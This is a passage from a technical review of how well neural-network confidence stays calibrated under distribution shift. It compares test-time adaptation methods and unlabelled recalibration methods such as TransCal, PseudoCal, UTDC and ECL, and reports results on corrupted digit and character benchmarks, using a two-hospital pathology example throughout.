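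The likely explanation is that new statistics had left the ImageNet networks underconfident. The ensemble results support this. A network's mean confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most its ECE, so a single network's mean confidence was at most 68.6%. An ensemble's mean confidence cannot be higher than that of its members, which puts it at most about 10 points above the ensemble's accuracy of 58.3%. The ensemble's ECE was 25.9%, so at least 7.8 points of it, and possibly much more, must have come from underconfidence. If every bin was underconfident, mean confidence was about 34% for the single networks and 32% for the ensemble.

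Tent's extra confidence would then have corrected existing underconfidence, as it probably did for the vision transformer of Niu and colleagues. Such a correction is partly luck, because nothing in the entropy loss stops confidence from rising once it matches accuracy. It also depends on the network, since Nado and colleagues found that new batch-normalization statistics improved the calibration of single networks on ImageNet-C.

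### Averaging several adapted networks

Zhou and Levine start from a problem with the usual Bayesian model of classification. In that model, unlabelled images carry no information about the classifier's parameters. To change this, they assume that target images mostly have clear labels, so parameters that give low entropy on those images become more probable. Each network then maximises

log q(θ) − (α/m) Σ_j H_j

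where θ stands for the parameters, H_j is the entropy for target image j, m is the number of target images and α sets the weight of the entropy term. The function q is an approximate probability distribution over parameters, estimated during source training. It penalises parameters that would fit the source data badly, so the method can update the whole network without keeping the source images.

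A single network adapted this way is still overconfident. On CIFAR-100-C, its ECE after one pass was 24.1%, slightly worse than Tent's. BACS therefore adapts ten networks trained from different starting points and averages their probabilities. If six are fully confident in "tumour" and four in "healthy", the average probability of "tumour" is 60%.

Most of the gain comes from the averaging. Averaging ten networks adapted with plain Tent gave an ECE of 5.9% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 6.5% for BACS. The main benefit of q is stability, since updating the whole network without it reduced accuracy to almost zero on many ImageNet-C corruptions. But q can also limit adaptation, which worked better without it on the shift from house numbers to MNIST.

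Ensembles improve accuracy, but a hospital must train, store, adapt and run ten networks instead of one. On ImageNet-C, averaging also raised Tent's ECE from 3.4% to 10.1%, presumably because it lowered the confidence of networks that were no longer overconfident. The assumption that labels are clear may also not hold in pathology, where even experts find some patches hard to label.

### Limiting how far confidence can rise

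Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, change the loss itself. They first tried Tent with the highest-entropy images left out of training, but it became overconfident and eventually collapsed all the same. Their replacement, Conservatively Minimizing Entropy (COME), adds an option for "I do not know" to the class probabilities. With S the sum of exp(z_k) over the K logits, it assigns

belief in class k = (exp(z_k) − 1) / S

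uncertainty = K / S

and minimises the entropy of this longer list. A patch with logits of 2.94 and 0 has a belief of 0.90 in "tumour" and an uncertainty of 0.10. If both logits were 3 higher, the softmax would still give 95%, but the uncertainty would be only 0.005. The loss can therefore distinguish two cases that look identical to ordinary entropy minimisation.

The second change treats the length of the logit vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient no longer pushes the model to scale up all the logits. If the length stays the same, the margin between two logits can be at most √2 times that length. Confidence could then rise from 95% to at most 98.5% for a patch with logits of 2.94 and 0, and from 62% to at most 67% for a patch with logits of 0.5 and 0.

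Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on confidence that depends on the network's original uncertainty about each image, but the limit is loose. In a two-class task with an original uncertainty of 0.10, the limit is above 99.9999%. The method's practical benefit must therefore come from how it changes training rather than from this limit.

On ImageNet-C at the strongest corruption level, COME raised the average accuracy of a vision transformer adapted with Tent from 52.8% to 61.2%. Most of the gain came from a few corruptions on which ordinary Tent collapsed. On snow, accuracy was 24.5% without adaptation, 10.5% with Tent, and 58.7% with Tent and COME. Fixing the length while keeping ordinary entropy gave nearly all of the average improvement, reaching 60.9%, but adding the uncertainty option raised accuracy on the worst corruption from 25.5% to 51.7%.

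COME takes a few lines of code and almost no extra computation. The evidence on calibration is weaker, because the main results give a false positive rate instead of ECE. This is the share of correct predictions flagged for review when the confidence cut-off is high enough to catch 95% of the mistakes. With COME, this rate fell from 70.1% to 66.5%, compared with 67.5% for the unadapted network. Confidence therefore separated right from wrong predictions slightly better, but this measure does not show whether 90% confidence meant 90% accuracy.

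### Agreement across altered copies

Nam and colleagues leave the adapted network alone and replace its confidence. Their method, Style Invariance as a Correctness Likelihood (SICL), makes several copies of an image's features after the first layer and gives each copy a different "style", meaning a different mean and spread in each channel:

f′ = σ′ × (f − μ)/σ + μ′

Here μ and σ are the original mean and standard deviation of a channel, and μ′ and σ′ are the same numbers with random noise added. The pattern within the channel, taken to be the image's content, stays the same. Confidence is the share of copies that receive the same predicted class as the original image, so if 16 of 20 copies agree, it is 80%. SICL then multiplies this value by a weight intended to lower confidence when the network has collapsed and its predictions depend mainly on style.

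Preserving the content helps calibration. In a preliminary test with 20 copies, adding noise to the pattern itself produced calibration errors more than four times as large as adding it to the style. Nam and colleagues also prefer SICL to dropout because dropout can remove the information that identifies the object.

SICL keeps the original predictions, so accuracy doesn't change. It needs no gradients or source data, but using 20 copies requires 20 extra passes through nearly the whole network for every image. Nam and colleagues report that its ECE was 13 points lower than that of earlier calibration methods, though they describe this figure as an average in one place and as a maximum in another.

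Agreement across styles is still only indirect evidence that a prediction is correct. If a network mistakes a benign structure for a tumour in every style, its predictions will agree fully and be wrong. The method also assumes that style is irrelevant to the label, which may not hold for tissue if the darkness of a stain carries diagnostic information.

### Learning the repair in advance

In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) do most of the training before deployment. They add small trainable modules, called adapters, to a frozen vision transformer and train them so that a corrupted image produces nearly the same features at each layer as a cleaner version of that image. If clean images are unavailable, the method can use pairs in which one copy is more heavily corrupted than the other.

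At test time, the method adjusts only one number per adapter, which sets the strength of that adapter's correction. It chooses these numbers by minimising entropy, as Tent does. But the network can now lower entropy only by strengthening or weakening corrections learned from matched images, so it is much less able to become confident without good reason.

On CIFAR-100-C at the strongest corruption level, the version without clean images raised a vision transformer's accuracy by 13.3 points to 74.9%. Its ECE was 9.5%, compared with 18.0% for earlier adaptation methods. For CLIP, accuracy rose by 11.6 points to 47.4% and ECE was 5.8%, compared with 14.7%. The method requires prior training on matched images at different levels of corruption. Developers can easily produce these for noise or blur, but for a new hospital's stain they would need a realistic simulation or slides of the same tissue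 prepared in both ways.

### Vision-language models

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". It can do this without training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. Test-time prompt tuning makes several altered copies of each image and adjusts the text to minimise the entropy of the model's average prediction across the copies.

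Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, measured what this does on ten datasets. Average accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.6%, but ECE rose from 4.7% to 11.7%. They replaced the entropy loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k)

where p is the prediction for the original image and q is the average prediction for the altered copies, after sharpening the confident ones and softening the rest. If the copies disagree, q is spread over several classes and the loss no longer favours a confident answer. Average accuracy rose to 65.7% and ECE fell to 3.7%, so the better calibration cost no accuracy. The method uses altered copies just as ordinary prompt tuning does, which keeps the extra computation small. It did not help everywhere, however. On satellite images, ECE was 9.6%, still above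 the 7.4% of unadapted CLIP.

Jiang and colleagues correct the confidence after adaptation instead. For each image, they compare the entropy of the adapted prediction with that of the original zero-shot prediction. If adaptation has lowered the entropy, they apply the smallest temperature that restores its original value. Otherwise they leave the prediction unchanged. Accuracy stays the same, and the main drawback is having to run the original model as well as the adapted one. Across five adaptation methods and 15 datasets, this method gave the lowest average ECE of the after-the-fact corrections they tested.

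The correction depends on the quality of the original network's confidence estimates. With two classes, equal entropy means equal confidence, so a corrected prediction can never be more confident than the original one. If the original confidence averaged 70% and adaptation raised accuracy from 70% to 85%, the corrected network will be underconfident by at least 15 points. If the original network was overconfident on the target data, restoring its entropy also restores that overconfidence, minus any gain in accuracy from adaptation.

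## Can confidence be recalibrated for the target without target labels?

Recalibrating without target labels requires another way to estimate target accuracy. Some methods estimate it from labelled source images that resemble the target. Others estimate it from the target images, with an assumption in place of the missing labels.

### Weighting the labelled source images

In the earlier example of clear and difficult patches, difficult ones were twice as common at the second hospital among patches with 95% confidence, and clear ones were two thirds as common. Suppose the first hospital counts each of its difficult patches twice and each clear one as two thirds of a patch. The accuracy on its own labelled patches then becomes

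0.75 × 2/3 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.90

This is the accuracy at the second hospital, although none of its labels entered the calculation. The factors 2 and 2/3 are importance weights.

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, apply the same idea to the loss that a calibration method minimises. For temperature scaling, write ℓ_T(x, y) for the loss on image x with true label y at temperature T, usually minus the logarithm of the probability given to y. The average loss on the target is

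E_t[ℓ_T] = ∫ Σ_y ℓ_T(x, y) p_t(y | x) p_t(x) dx

Under covariate shift, p_s(y | x) can replace p_t(y | x). Multiplying and dividing by p_s(x) then gives

E_t[ℓ_T] = ∫ Σ_y ℓ_T(x, y) p_s(y | x) p_s(x) × p_t(x)/p_s(x) dx = E_s[w(x) ℓ_T]

Weighted temperature scaling needs only source labels and the weights w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x). It chooses the temperature T that minimises the weighted average loss on labelled source validation images. Its justification fails if p(y | x) differs between the source and target hospitals, or if the target contains kinds of image that the source never produces.

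Pampari and Ermon first tested the method with weights known to be correct. They built two-class tasks from CIFAR-10 photographs. In one task, the class ratio was 1 to 4 in the source and 4 to 1 in the target, so the weights were 4 and 0.25. (This is label shift, but it also counts as covariate shift if every image can belong to only one class.) The network's ECE on the target was 13.4%, and ordinary temperature scaling on the source lowered it only to 12.4%. Using the weights lowered it to 3.0%, close to the 2.7% achieved with target labels. Adding enough random noise to the weights, however, made the result worse than no calibration.

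### Estimating the weights with a discriminator

Nobody knows p_s(x) or p_t(x) for real images, but the weights require only their ratio. A discriminator, which is a second classifier trained to tell source images from target images, can estimate it. If d(x) is the probability it gives to "target", Bayes' rule yields

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) × d(x) / (1 − d(x))

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of source and target images used to train it. With equal numbers, a source patch that the discriminator rates as 90% likely to be from the target gets a weight of 9, and one rated at 20% gets 0.25. This step uses unlabelled target images, and it is the only step that does.

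A discriminator trained on pixels could recognise the second hospital's stain almost every time, and nearly all source patches would then get a weight close to zero. Pampari and Ermon therefore train it on a network's internal features, preferably from a network already adapted to make source and target features look alike. However, covariate shift in the images does not guarantee covariate shift in the features. If the features no longer encode the stain, patches with the same features may contain tumour more often at one hospital than at the other.

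With estimated weights, the results were mixed. Pampari and Ermon adapted a small network from MNIST to USPS, a set of postal digits. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced its ECE on USPS from 20.6% to 19.6%, weighted scaling reduced it to 13.0%, and scaling with target labels reduced it to 4.2%. They also tested networks on photographs of office objects. For a network trained on webcam images and tested on Amazon images, ECE was 13.6% with ordinary scaling and 3.9% with weighted scaling. For a network trained on Amazon images and tested on webcam images, ECE was 3.6% without calibration, 4.5% with ordinary scaling and 8.1% with weighted scaling. Pampari and Ermon suggest that the discriminator overfitted because the Amazon set was so much larger than the webcam set.

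### A thousand labelled images can be worth 39

Even correct weights have a cost, because a few images may end up deciding the result. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

It equals the number of images when all weights are the same. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled patches, of which 10 closely resemble the target and have a weight of 50, while the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. Then

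n_eff = (10 × 50 + 990 × 0.5)² / (10 × 50² + 990 × 0.5²) = 995² / 25,247.5 ≈ 39

The 10 heavy patches hold half the total weight, so one mistake among them lowers the weighted accuracy by 5 points. If accuracy is about 90%, its standard error is roughly 5 points, compared with 1 point for 1,000 equally weighted patches. Collecting more unlabelled target patches would make the weights more precise but would not add labelled source patches that resemble the target.

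Pampari and Ermon bound the variance of the weighted loss, and their bound grows with the Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. In its simplest form, this divergence is the average squared weight, which is about 25 in the example. The effective sample size, n_eff, is approximately the number of images divided by this divergence, so aligning the features raises n_eff by reducing the divergence.

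### Aligning features and shrinking weights

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, align source and target features as part of calibration. They add a layer to the network and train it so that a discriminator cannot distinguish source features from target features. They then fit the temperature by minimising a weighted squared error. The original network still makes the predictions, and the network with the extra layer supplies the confidence.

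They also prove that the target calibration error is at most the weighted error plus a penalty for an imperfect discriminator. The penalty is multiplied by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. If U is 50, this factor is about 6.8 million. The bound shows why large weights are dangerous, but it is too loose to be useful when they occur.

The table shows the average ECE over ten runs for networks that Park and colleagues transferred between MNIST, USPS and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

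| Source and target | No calibration | Source temperature | Weights only | Weights and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST to USPS | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 33.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |

The full method beat the source temperature in all four cases, but by less than 2 points in two of them. From MNIST to SVHN, its advantage was 1.7 points, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points between runs. This variation matters to a hospital, which would probably run the method once. Park and colleagues attribute the variation to the discriminator, which gave the same source images very different weights from run to run. Most MNIST images had weights near zero in this case, so the temperature depended on a few of them.

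In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) propose TransCal, which changes the method in three ways. It minimises a weighted ECE instead of a squared error or log loss, because the latter two also depend on how well the predictions separate the classes. It raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the largest weights most. It also corrects the estimated error for chance fluctuations in quantities with a known average, such as the weights, whose mean should be 1.

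In the example of 1,000 patches, λ = 0.5 would change the weights of 50 and 0.5 to 7.1 and 0.7 and raise the effective sample size from 39 to 597. But the 10 patches that resemble the target would hold 9% of the total weight instead of 50%, so the estimate would mostly describe the source again. TransCal chooses λ and the temperature together to minimise the estimated calibration error. The user therefore does not have to set λ, but the λ that makes the weighted source images look best calibrated is not necessarily the one that best represents the target.

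On Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in 65 classes, TransCal lowered the average ECE of an adapted network from 26.8% to 13.5%. Temperature scaling on source data reached 16.8%, and calibration with target labels reached 6.2%. TransCal can also help on text: on product reviews, it lowered ECE from 16.7% to 5.9%.

### Why weighting often leaves networks overconfident

Other researchers got much worse results from TransCal. Penso and Goldberger (*Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, 2024) ran the original code on a similar network and similar Office-Home tasks. Adaptive ECE was 31.3% without calibration, 16.7% with a source temperature and 22.1% with TransCal. Hu, Liang and colleagues (*Pseudo-Calibration*, 2024) found that TransCal raised average ECE from 12.6% to 17.7% on DomainNet, a larger collection of photographs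 and drawings.

Penso and Goldberger offer a convincing explanation. In one Office-Home task, they sorted the labelled source images into five groups by how much they resembled the target. The network was about equally accurate in all five, and much more accurate than on the target. Weights unrelated to correctness cannot change the estimated accuracy, by the covariance formula given earlier. The estimate therefore stayed close to the source accuracy, and TransCal chose temperatures that were too low, 1.6 on average when the best value was 2.9.

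The fall in accuracy must have come from something the weighted source images did not represent. The target may have contained images unlike any in the source, or the same features may have had different labels in the two sets. Weighting cannot correct either problem, so it is better suited to a hospital that has a different mix of familiar cases than to one that uses an unfamiliar stain.

### PseudoCal: blending target images

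Hu and colleagues avoid source labels entirely. They reason that correct predictions lower the best temperature and wrong ones raise it. A stand-in set with about as many right and wrong predictions as the target, at similar confidence levels, should therefore need a similar temperature.

Pseudo-labels alone cannot provide such a set, because every prediction would count as correct and the fitted temperature would fall towards zero. PseudoCal creates mistakes by blending pairs of target images that the network assigns to different classes:

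x_new = 0.65 x_i + 0.35 x_j

Each blend is labelled with the predicted class of x_i, the image with the larger share. If a patch predicted as "tumour" makes up 65% of a blend, the network's prediction for the blend counts as correct if it is still "tumour" and as a mistake if it is now "healthy". If 800 of 1,000 blends keep their label, accuracy on the stand-in set is 80%. Ordinary temperature scaling on all the blends then gives the temperature for the real images.

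The method works if the network tends to misclassify the same images that a small disturbance can move into another class. Hu and colleagues derive this from the cluster assumption, which holds that classes form separate groups and most mistakes lie near the boundaries between them. But a network may also make mistakes far from any boundary. If it confidently mistakes a benign structure for a tumour, blends of that image will keep the label "tumour" and count as correct.

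The share of the larger image also affects the number of mistakes. A share near 50% produces too many, and one near 100% almost none. Hu and colleagues used 65% in every experiment and found that values between 60% and 80% worked best. This evidence is useful in practice, but no theory links 65% to the true error rate on a new set of images.

PseudoCal lowered the average ECE across six adaptation methods from 17.1% to 5.2% on Office-Home and from 12.6% to 2.8% on DomainNet. Calibrating with target labels lowered it to 2.2% and 1.3%, respectively. PseudoCal depends on blending images from different classes. On one task with office objects, ECE was 16.4% without calibration and 4.4% with PseudoCal, but it rose to 32.5% with plain pseudo-labels and 19.3% when the blended images came from the same predicted class.

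PseudoCal also suits source-free adaptation because it needs only the adapted network and target images. Hu and colleagues used SHOT to adapt a network from ImageNet photographs to sketches, and PseudoCal cut its ECE from 34.7% to 8.4%, although its accuracy was only 34%. With another source-free method, accuracy was 22% and PseudoCal cut ECE only from 58.9% to 47.8%.

Hu and colleagues applied PseudoCal to the same network at several stages of adaptation. The results show how the method fails when predictions are too poor.

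| Accuracy | ECE without calibration | ECE with PseudoCal |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7.7% | 34.9% |
| 37% | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| 49% | 22.3% | 3.7% |

At 11% accuracy, the predicted classes rarely matched the true ones, so the blends did not reproduce the real pattern of mistakes. PseudoCal can also slightly raise ECE that is already low, and a hospital without target labels cannot tell whether its ECE is low. Hu and colleagues add that the method may fail with only a small batch of target images.

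### UTDC: fitting confidence to an estimated accuracy

Penso and Goldberger point out that calibration needs only the average accuracy in each confidence bin, not knowledge of which predictions are correct. Their method, Unsupervised Target Domain Calibration (UTDC), estimates these averages and then searches for the temperature that brings the target confidence closest to them.

The method starts by estimating overall target accuracy, which can be done in several ways. Penso and Goldberger mostly use a technique that makes 50 altered copies of the labelled source image set, for example by blurring or cropping the images. The labels are still known, so they can measure the network's accuracy on each copy. They also measure how far the network's features for each copy have moved from those for the originals. They then fit a straight line to these 50 points and use it to predict target accuracy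 from how far the target features have moved.

A simpler technique uses a confidence threshold. If the network is right on 95% of source images, the user picks the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 95% of those images. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 80% of target images, the estimated target accuracy is 80%. This is quick but can fail badly after entropy minimisation. If adaptation has pushed confidence above the threshold on almost every target image, the estimate will be close to 100% however many mistakes the network makes.

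UTDC then divides the source images into equally full confidence bins and scales the accuracy of each bin by the same factor:

estimated target accuracy in bin m = source accuracy in bin m × (estimated target accuracy / source accuracy)

Suppose three bins have source accuracies of 91%, 95% and 99%, and the overall source accuracy is 95%. If the estimated target accuracy is 80%, the method multiplies each bin's accuracy by 80/95, or about 0.84, which gives estimated target accuracies of 77%, 80% and 83%. It then raises the temperature to bring the mean confidence in each target bin as close as possible to these estimates.

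The method therefore depends on the estimate of overall accuracy and on the assumption that accuracy falls in the same proportion at every confidence level. This assumption fails in the example of clear and difficult patches. Overall accuracy was 90% at both hospitals, so UTDC would use a factor of 1 and estimate accuracies of 95% and 85% for the two halves. Because these match the network's confidence, UTDC would leave the temperature at 1. But the network was 90% accurate on both halves, so the ECE of 5 points would remain even though the estimate of overall accuracy was correct.

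If a network's mean confidence is matched to an estimate of its overall accuracy, its ECE is at least as large as the error in that estimate, because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. An estimate that is 5 points too high therefore gives an ECE of at least 5 points. On the four image datasets that Penso and Goldberger tested, their preferred method's estimates were off by 3 to 5 points on average.

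The table gives adaptive ECE averaged over three adapted networks. VisDA is the earlier task of moving from synthetic to real images.

| Collection | No calibration | UTDC | UTDC with the true overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 28.4% | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| VisDA | 31.6% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| DomainNet | 16.7% | 7.2% | 5.8% |

The last column shows that a better accuracy estimate could reduce the error substantially on VisDA but only modestly on DomainNet, where using the true overall accuracy still left an error of 5.8%. Temperature scaling with all the target labels left an error of only about 1.3% there, so the equal-proportion assumption probably accounts for much of the 5.8%.

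### Training the network to be less certain on target images

PseudoCal and UTDC leave the classifier unchanged. In *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020) instead use unlabelled target inputs while training a Bayesian neural network. Such a network has a probability distribution over its parameters, called the posterior, rather than one fixed set. If parameter values that fit the training data equally well give different predictions for a patient, the predictions have high variance and the network is uncertain.

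Exact Bayesian inference with a suitable prior would produce the right uncertainty on the target from labelled source data alone. But it is not practical for neural networks, and common approximations tend to be overconfident under shift. Chan and colleagues use posterior regularisation, which adds a term to the training loss that makes variance high on target inputs and low on source inputs.

Write v(x) for the variance of the prediction on input x. They convert it to a number between 0 and 1,

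z(x) = v(x) / (1 + v(x))

and treat z(x) as the probability that x comes from the target. The extra term is the usual loss of a source-versus-target discriminator:

Ω = −Σ_source log(1 − z(x)) − Σ_target log z(x)

Raising the variance from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers this loss by 1.25 on a target input but raises it by only 0.13 on a source input. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, and ignoring the rest of the training loss, Ω is smallest when v(x) equals p_t(x)/p_s(x). This ratio is again the importance weight, but here it sets the desired uncertainty at x instead of the influence of a labelled example. The variance is therefore high in regions with many target inputs and few source inputs, and stays low where the source covers the region well.

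Chan and colleagues implement this with dropout, running the network several times and measuring how much its predictions vary. Ordinary dropout uses the same rate for every input, but their version can raise the rate where target inputs are common and source inputs are rare.

They apply the method to predicting mortality among prostate cancer patients in one country, using labelled records from another country with a different patient population. They report that it substantially improved uncertainty estimates under covariate shift and was competitive with other Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. The setting is close to the two-hospital problem, but patient records are tables of measurements, so the results may not hold for images, which can differ in many ways unrelated to the diagnosis.

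The extra term depends on how unfamiliar an input is, not on how often the network is wrong on such inputs. If a second hospital's scanner changes the colour balance without causing any mistakes, the term will still raise uncertainty and may make the network underconfident. A separate setting controls the term's weight, and choosing the value that gives the best calibration would require target labels.

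### ECL: comparing estimated accuracy at each confidence level

Dong and colleagues' expectation consistency loss (ECL) also changes the network during training, but it uses an estimate of correctness. Their condition implies that a network calibrated on the source is also calibrated on the target when images with the same confidence are, on average, equally likely to be classified correctly in both.

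To estimate that likelihood, they attach a second output layer, or head, to the network's features. In the version for top-label calibration, this head estimates the probability that the network's prediction is right. They train it on source labels, without letting it change the features, and also calibrate it on the source. They then sort images from both sets into confidence bins and compute

L = Σ_j (n_tj / n_t) × |a_sj − a_tj|

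where a_sj and a_tj are the head's mean estimates for source and target images in bin j, and n_tj / n_t is the share of target images in that bin. Suppose 40% of target patches have about 95% confidence, and the head estimates that 95% of such predictions are right at the source but only 88% at the target. This bin then adds 2.8 points to the loss. Training lowers the loss by changing which images receive which confidence, for example by moving doubtful target patches out of the bin.

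The bins are soft, like the histogram bins in Feature Restoration. With only 100 images per batch, a bin may hold just a few, so its two averages will differ by chance even if the true averages are equal. As with ECE in small samples, taking the absolute value of the difference turns this noise into a systematic error. Dong and colleagues therefore keep running averages for every bin across batches. They also prove how quickly the loss estimate improves with more images.

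ECL does not divide by the density of source images, so an image unlike any in the source cannot receive an enormous weight. But the head's estimate for such an image still depends on training with source labels alone. If a new stain makes the head's estimates too high, they may be 95% for both hospitals while true accuracy at the second is 80%. The loss would then be zero, and the overconfidence would remain. ECL also assumes that p(y | x) is unchanged, and it is designed only to make the target as well calibrated as the source.

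It also requires a new training run and access to source and target images at the same time. Retraining can change accuracy, but in the experiments on top-label calibration, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points and rose by at most 2.1.

### Results on MNIST, USPS and SVHN

Dong and colleagues compared these approaches on three collections of digits, using one as the target and the other two combined as the source. The table shows ECE for LeNet-5, a small network, averaged over ten runs. It includes distributionally robust learning, an earlier method that trains a network to perform well under unfavourable assumptions about the target.

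| Method | Target MNIST | Target USPS | Target SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.3% | 22.9% | 61.9% |
| Source temperature | 27.7% | 22.7% | 61.3% |
| TransCal | 26.9% | 21.8% | 63.7% |
| Distributionally robust learning | 22.3% | 15.5% | 23.7% |
| PseudoCal | 9.1% | 8.9% | 52.4% |
| ECL | 8.5% | 8.1% | 21.5% |
| Calibration with target labels | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

TransCal made almost no difference, which agrees with the poor results on photographs and drawings reported by Penso and Goldberger and by Hu and colleagues. It helped more when Dong and colleagues moved a vision transformer from ImageNet photographs to sketches, where ECE was 55.8% without calibration, 32.7% with TransCal, 15.7% with PseudoCal and 12.9% with ECL.

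With MNIST as the target, ECL beat PseudoCal by 0.6 points, less than either method's standard deviation across runs. With USPS as the target and a 20-layer network, PseudoCal was slightly better, at 5.0% against 5.3%. A hospital facing a moderate shift would therefore lose little by choosing PseudoCal, which needs no source images or retraining.

The two methods differed clearly on the harder shift to SVHN. PseudoCal left an ECE of 52.4%, probably because the predictions were too inaccurate to give useful pseudo-labels. If the uncalibrated network was overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy was at most 38%. ECL reduced ECE by 40 points while accuracy rose by less than 2, so nearly all the improvement came from lower confidence. Distributionally robust learning achieved an ECE within about 2 points of ECL's. With larger networks, ECL left an ECE of 37% to 38% on SVHN, whereas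 calibration with target labels brought it below 1%.

The choice of network and training data can matter as much as the choice of method. Park and colleagues trained on MNIST alone, and a source temperature removed most of their network's calibration error on SVHN. Dong and colleagues used a different network and trained on both MNIST and USPS, and the same technique made almost no difference.

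## What happens to calibration error on corrupted digits and characters?

Corrupted digits and characters allow a controlled comparison of adaptation methods, because researchers know exactly what changed and the correct labels stay the same. Eastwood and colleagues found that nearly all the methods they tested lower ECE on corrupted digits. On characters, which have more classes and harsher shifts, methods that raise a model's confidence often leave it badly overconfident.

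### MNIST-C and EMNIST-DA

Mu and Gilmer (2019) created *MNIST-C* by applying 15 corruptions to the MNIST test digits, including noise, blur, fog, rotation and lines drawn across the digit. From 31 candidates, they chose a varied set of corruptions that cause networks to make errors but leave the digits legible to people. A simple network misclassified 0.8% of the clean digits and 8.8% of the corrupted ones.

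Eastwood and colleagues found that several adaptation methods could solve MNIST-C, because it has only ten classes and its corruptions are fairly mild. To better distinguish between the methods, they made EMNIST-DA from EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters. *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with 47 classes, ten for digits and 37 for letters. Fifteen letters whose capital and small forms look alike, such as C and O, have one class each instead of two. The balanced version has 2,400 training images and 400 test images per class.

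EMNIST-DA applies 13 shifts to the test images. Eight are fairly simple changes such as noise, blur, fog or inverted pixels. The other five recolour the character and its background separately, using bricks, crystals, grass, oranges or sky. Eastwood and colleagues included several shifts that greatly reduce a network's accuracy but are simple to undo in principle. Without adaptation, their five-layer network correctly classified 89.4% of clean characters, 78.5% of those with shot noise (random speckle) and 2.3% of those on grass, about the rate of random guessing.

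### Why MNIST-C hides overconfidence

Averaged over the 15 digit corruptions, ECE was 7.2% without adaptation, 4.1% with AdaBN and between 2.0% and 3.1% with the other methods. The table separates the "translate" corruption, which moves the digit within the image, from the other 14.

| Method | Accuracy, other 14 | ECE, other 14 | Accuracy, translate | ECE, translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 87.7% | 5.9% | 64.6% | 25.2% |
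| AdaBN | 96.3% | 2.4% | 64.4% | 28.6% |
| Pseudo-labels | 98.5% | 1.3% | 69.5% | 29.0% |
| SHOT-IM | 98.9% | 0.8% | 75.1% | 24.2% |
| SHOT | 99.1% | 0.8% | 78.7% | 19.2% |
| Feature Restoration | 98.1% | 1.4% | 76.7% | 18.8% |
| BUFR | 98.7% | 0.8% | 64.5% | 33.7% |

On the other 14 corruptions, SHOT-IM and BUFR have the same ECE, although SHOT-IM minimises entropy, which trains the network to be certain, and BUFR does not. A network that is right on 98.9% of images can be overconfident by at most 1.1 points on average, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Entropy minimisation therefore does little visible harm to calibration here.

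The improvement over the unadapted network also comes from a few corruptions. Fog, translation and Canny edges (which replaces the digit with its outline) account for two thirds of the unadapted network's average ECE. On fog, AdaBN raised accuracy from 30.1% to 93.9% and cut ECE from 26.4% to 3.5%. On seven other corruptions, the unadapted network's ECE was already 2.0% or less, so adaptation could not lower it much.

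SHOT even shows some underconfidence on the easiest digits. On the brightness corruption, it misclassified 0.5% of images but had an ECE of 0.9%. Overconfidence cannot contribute more than the error rate, so about 0.4 points must come from underconfidence. A likely cause is that SHOT trains the source network with label smoothing, which replaces the usual 100% target for the true class with a slightly lower one.

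### Digits in the wrong place

Under the translation corruption, adaptation increased calibration error because it restored confidence but not accuracy. AdaBN and BUFR both left average accuracy at about 64.5%, while ECE rose from 25.2% to 28.6% with AdaBN and to 33.7% with BUFR.

AdaBN has little to correct in the convolutional layers, because their means and variances are computed over every position in the image and barely change when the same strokes appear a few pixels away. BUFR's problem is that it brings the logits back to their source distribution, where the network's confidence was almost always close to 100%. Its accuracy and ECE on translated digits add up to 98.2%, compared with 89.8% for the unadapted network, which suggests that it restored the source level of confidence without restoring the meaning of the features.

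Eastwood and colleagues attribute the poor results to the last layer, which these methods keep fixed even though it no longer suits the translated digits. But SHOT, SHOT-IM and Feature Restoration also keep it fixed, and they raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points and lowered ECE, so a fixed last layer does not rule out improvement. SHOT-IM's accuracy rose by 10.5 points, but its ECE fell by only 1.0 point because its confidence rose almost as much.

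The translated digits still contain enough information to classify them. Mu and Gilmer fine-tuned their network on labelled translated digits, and its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 99.1%. Without such training, three newer classifiers designed to express uncertainty were right on only 53% to 62% of digits moved to the right (*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, 2025). But their uncertainty scores tended to be higher for moved digits than for unmoved ones, so a user could at least detect the shift.

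Calibrating on clean digits does not help much either. Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST digits and moved them sideways by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell similarly for every method they compared, but the Brier scores differed. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean digits, yet nearly all the other methods had better Brier scores under shift. An approximate Bayesian network did best under strong shift and had the lowest confidence on shifted digits, although it was the least accurate on clean ones.

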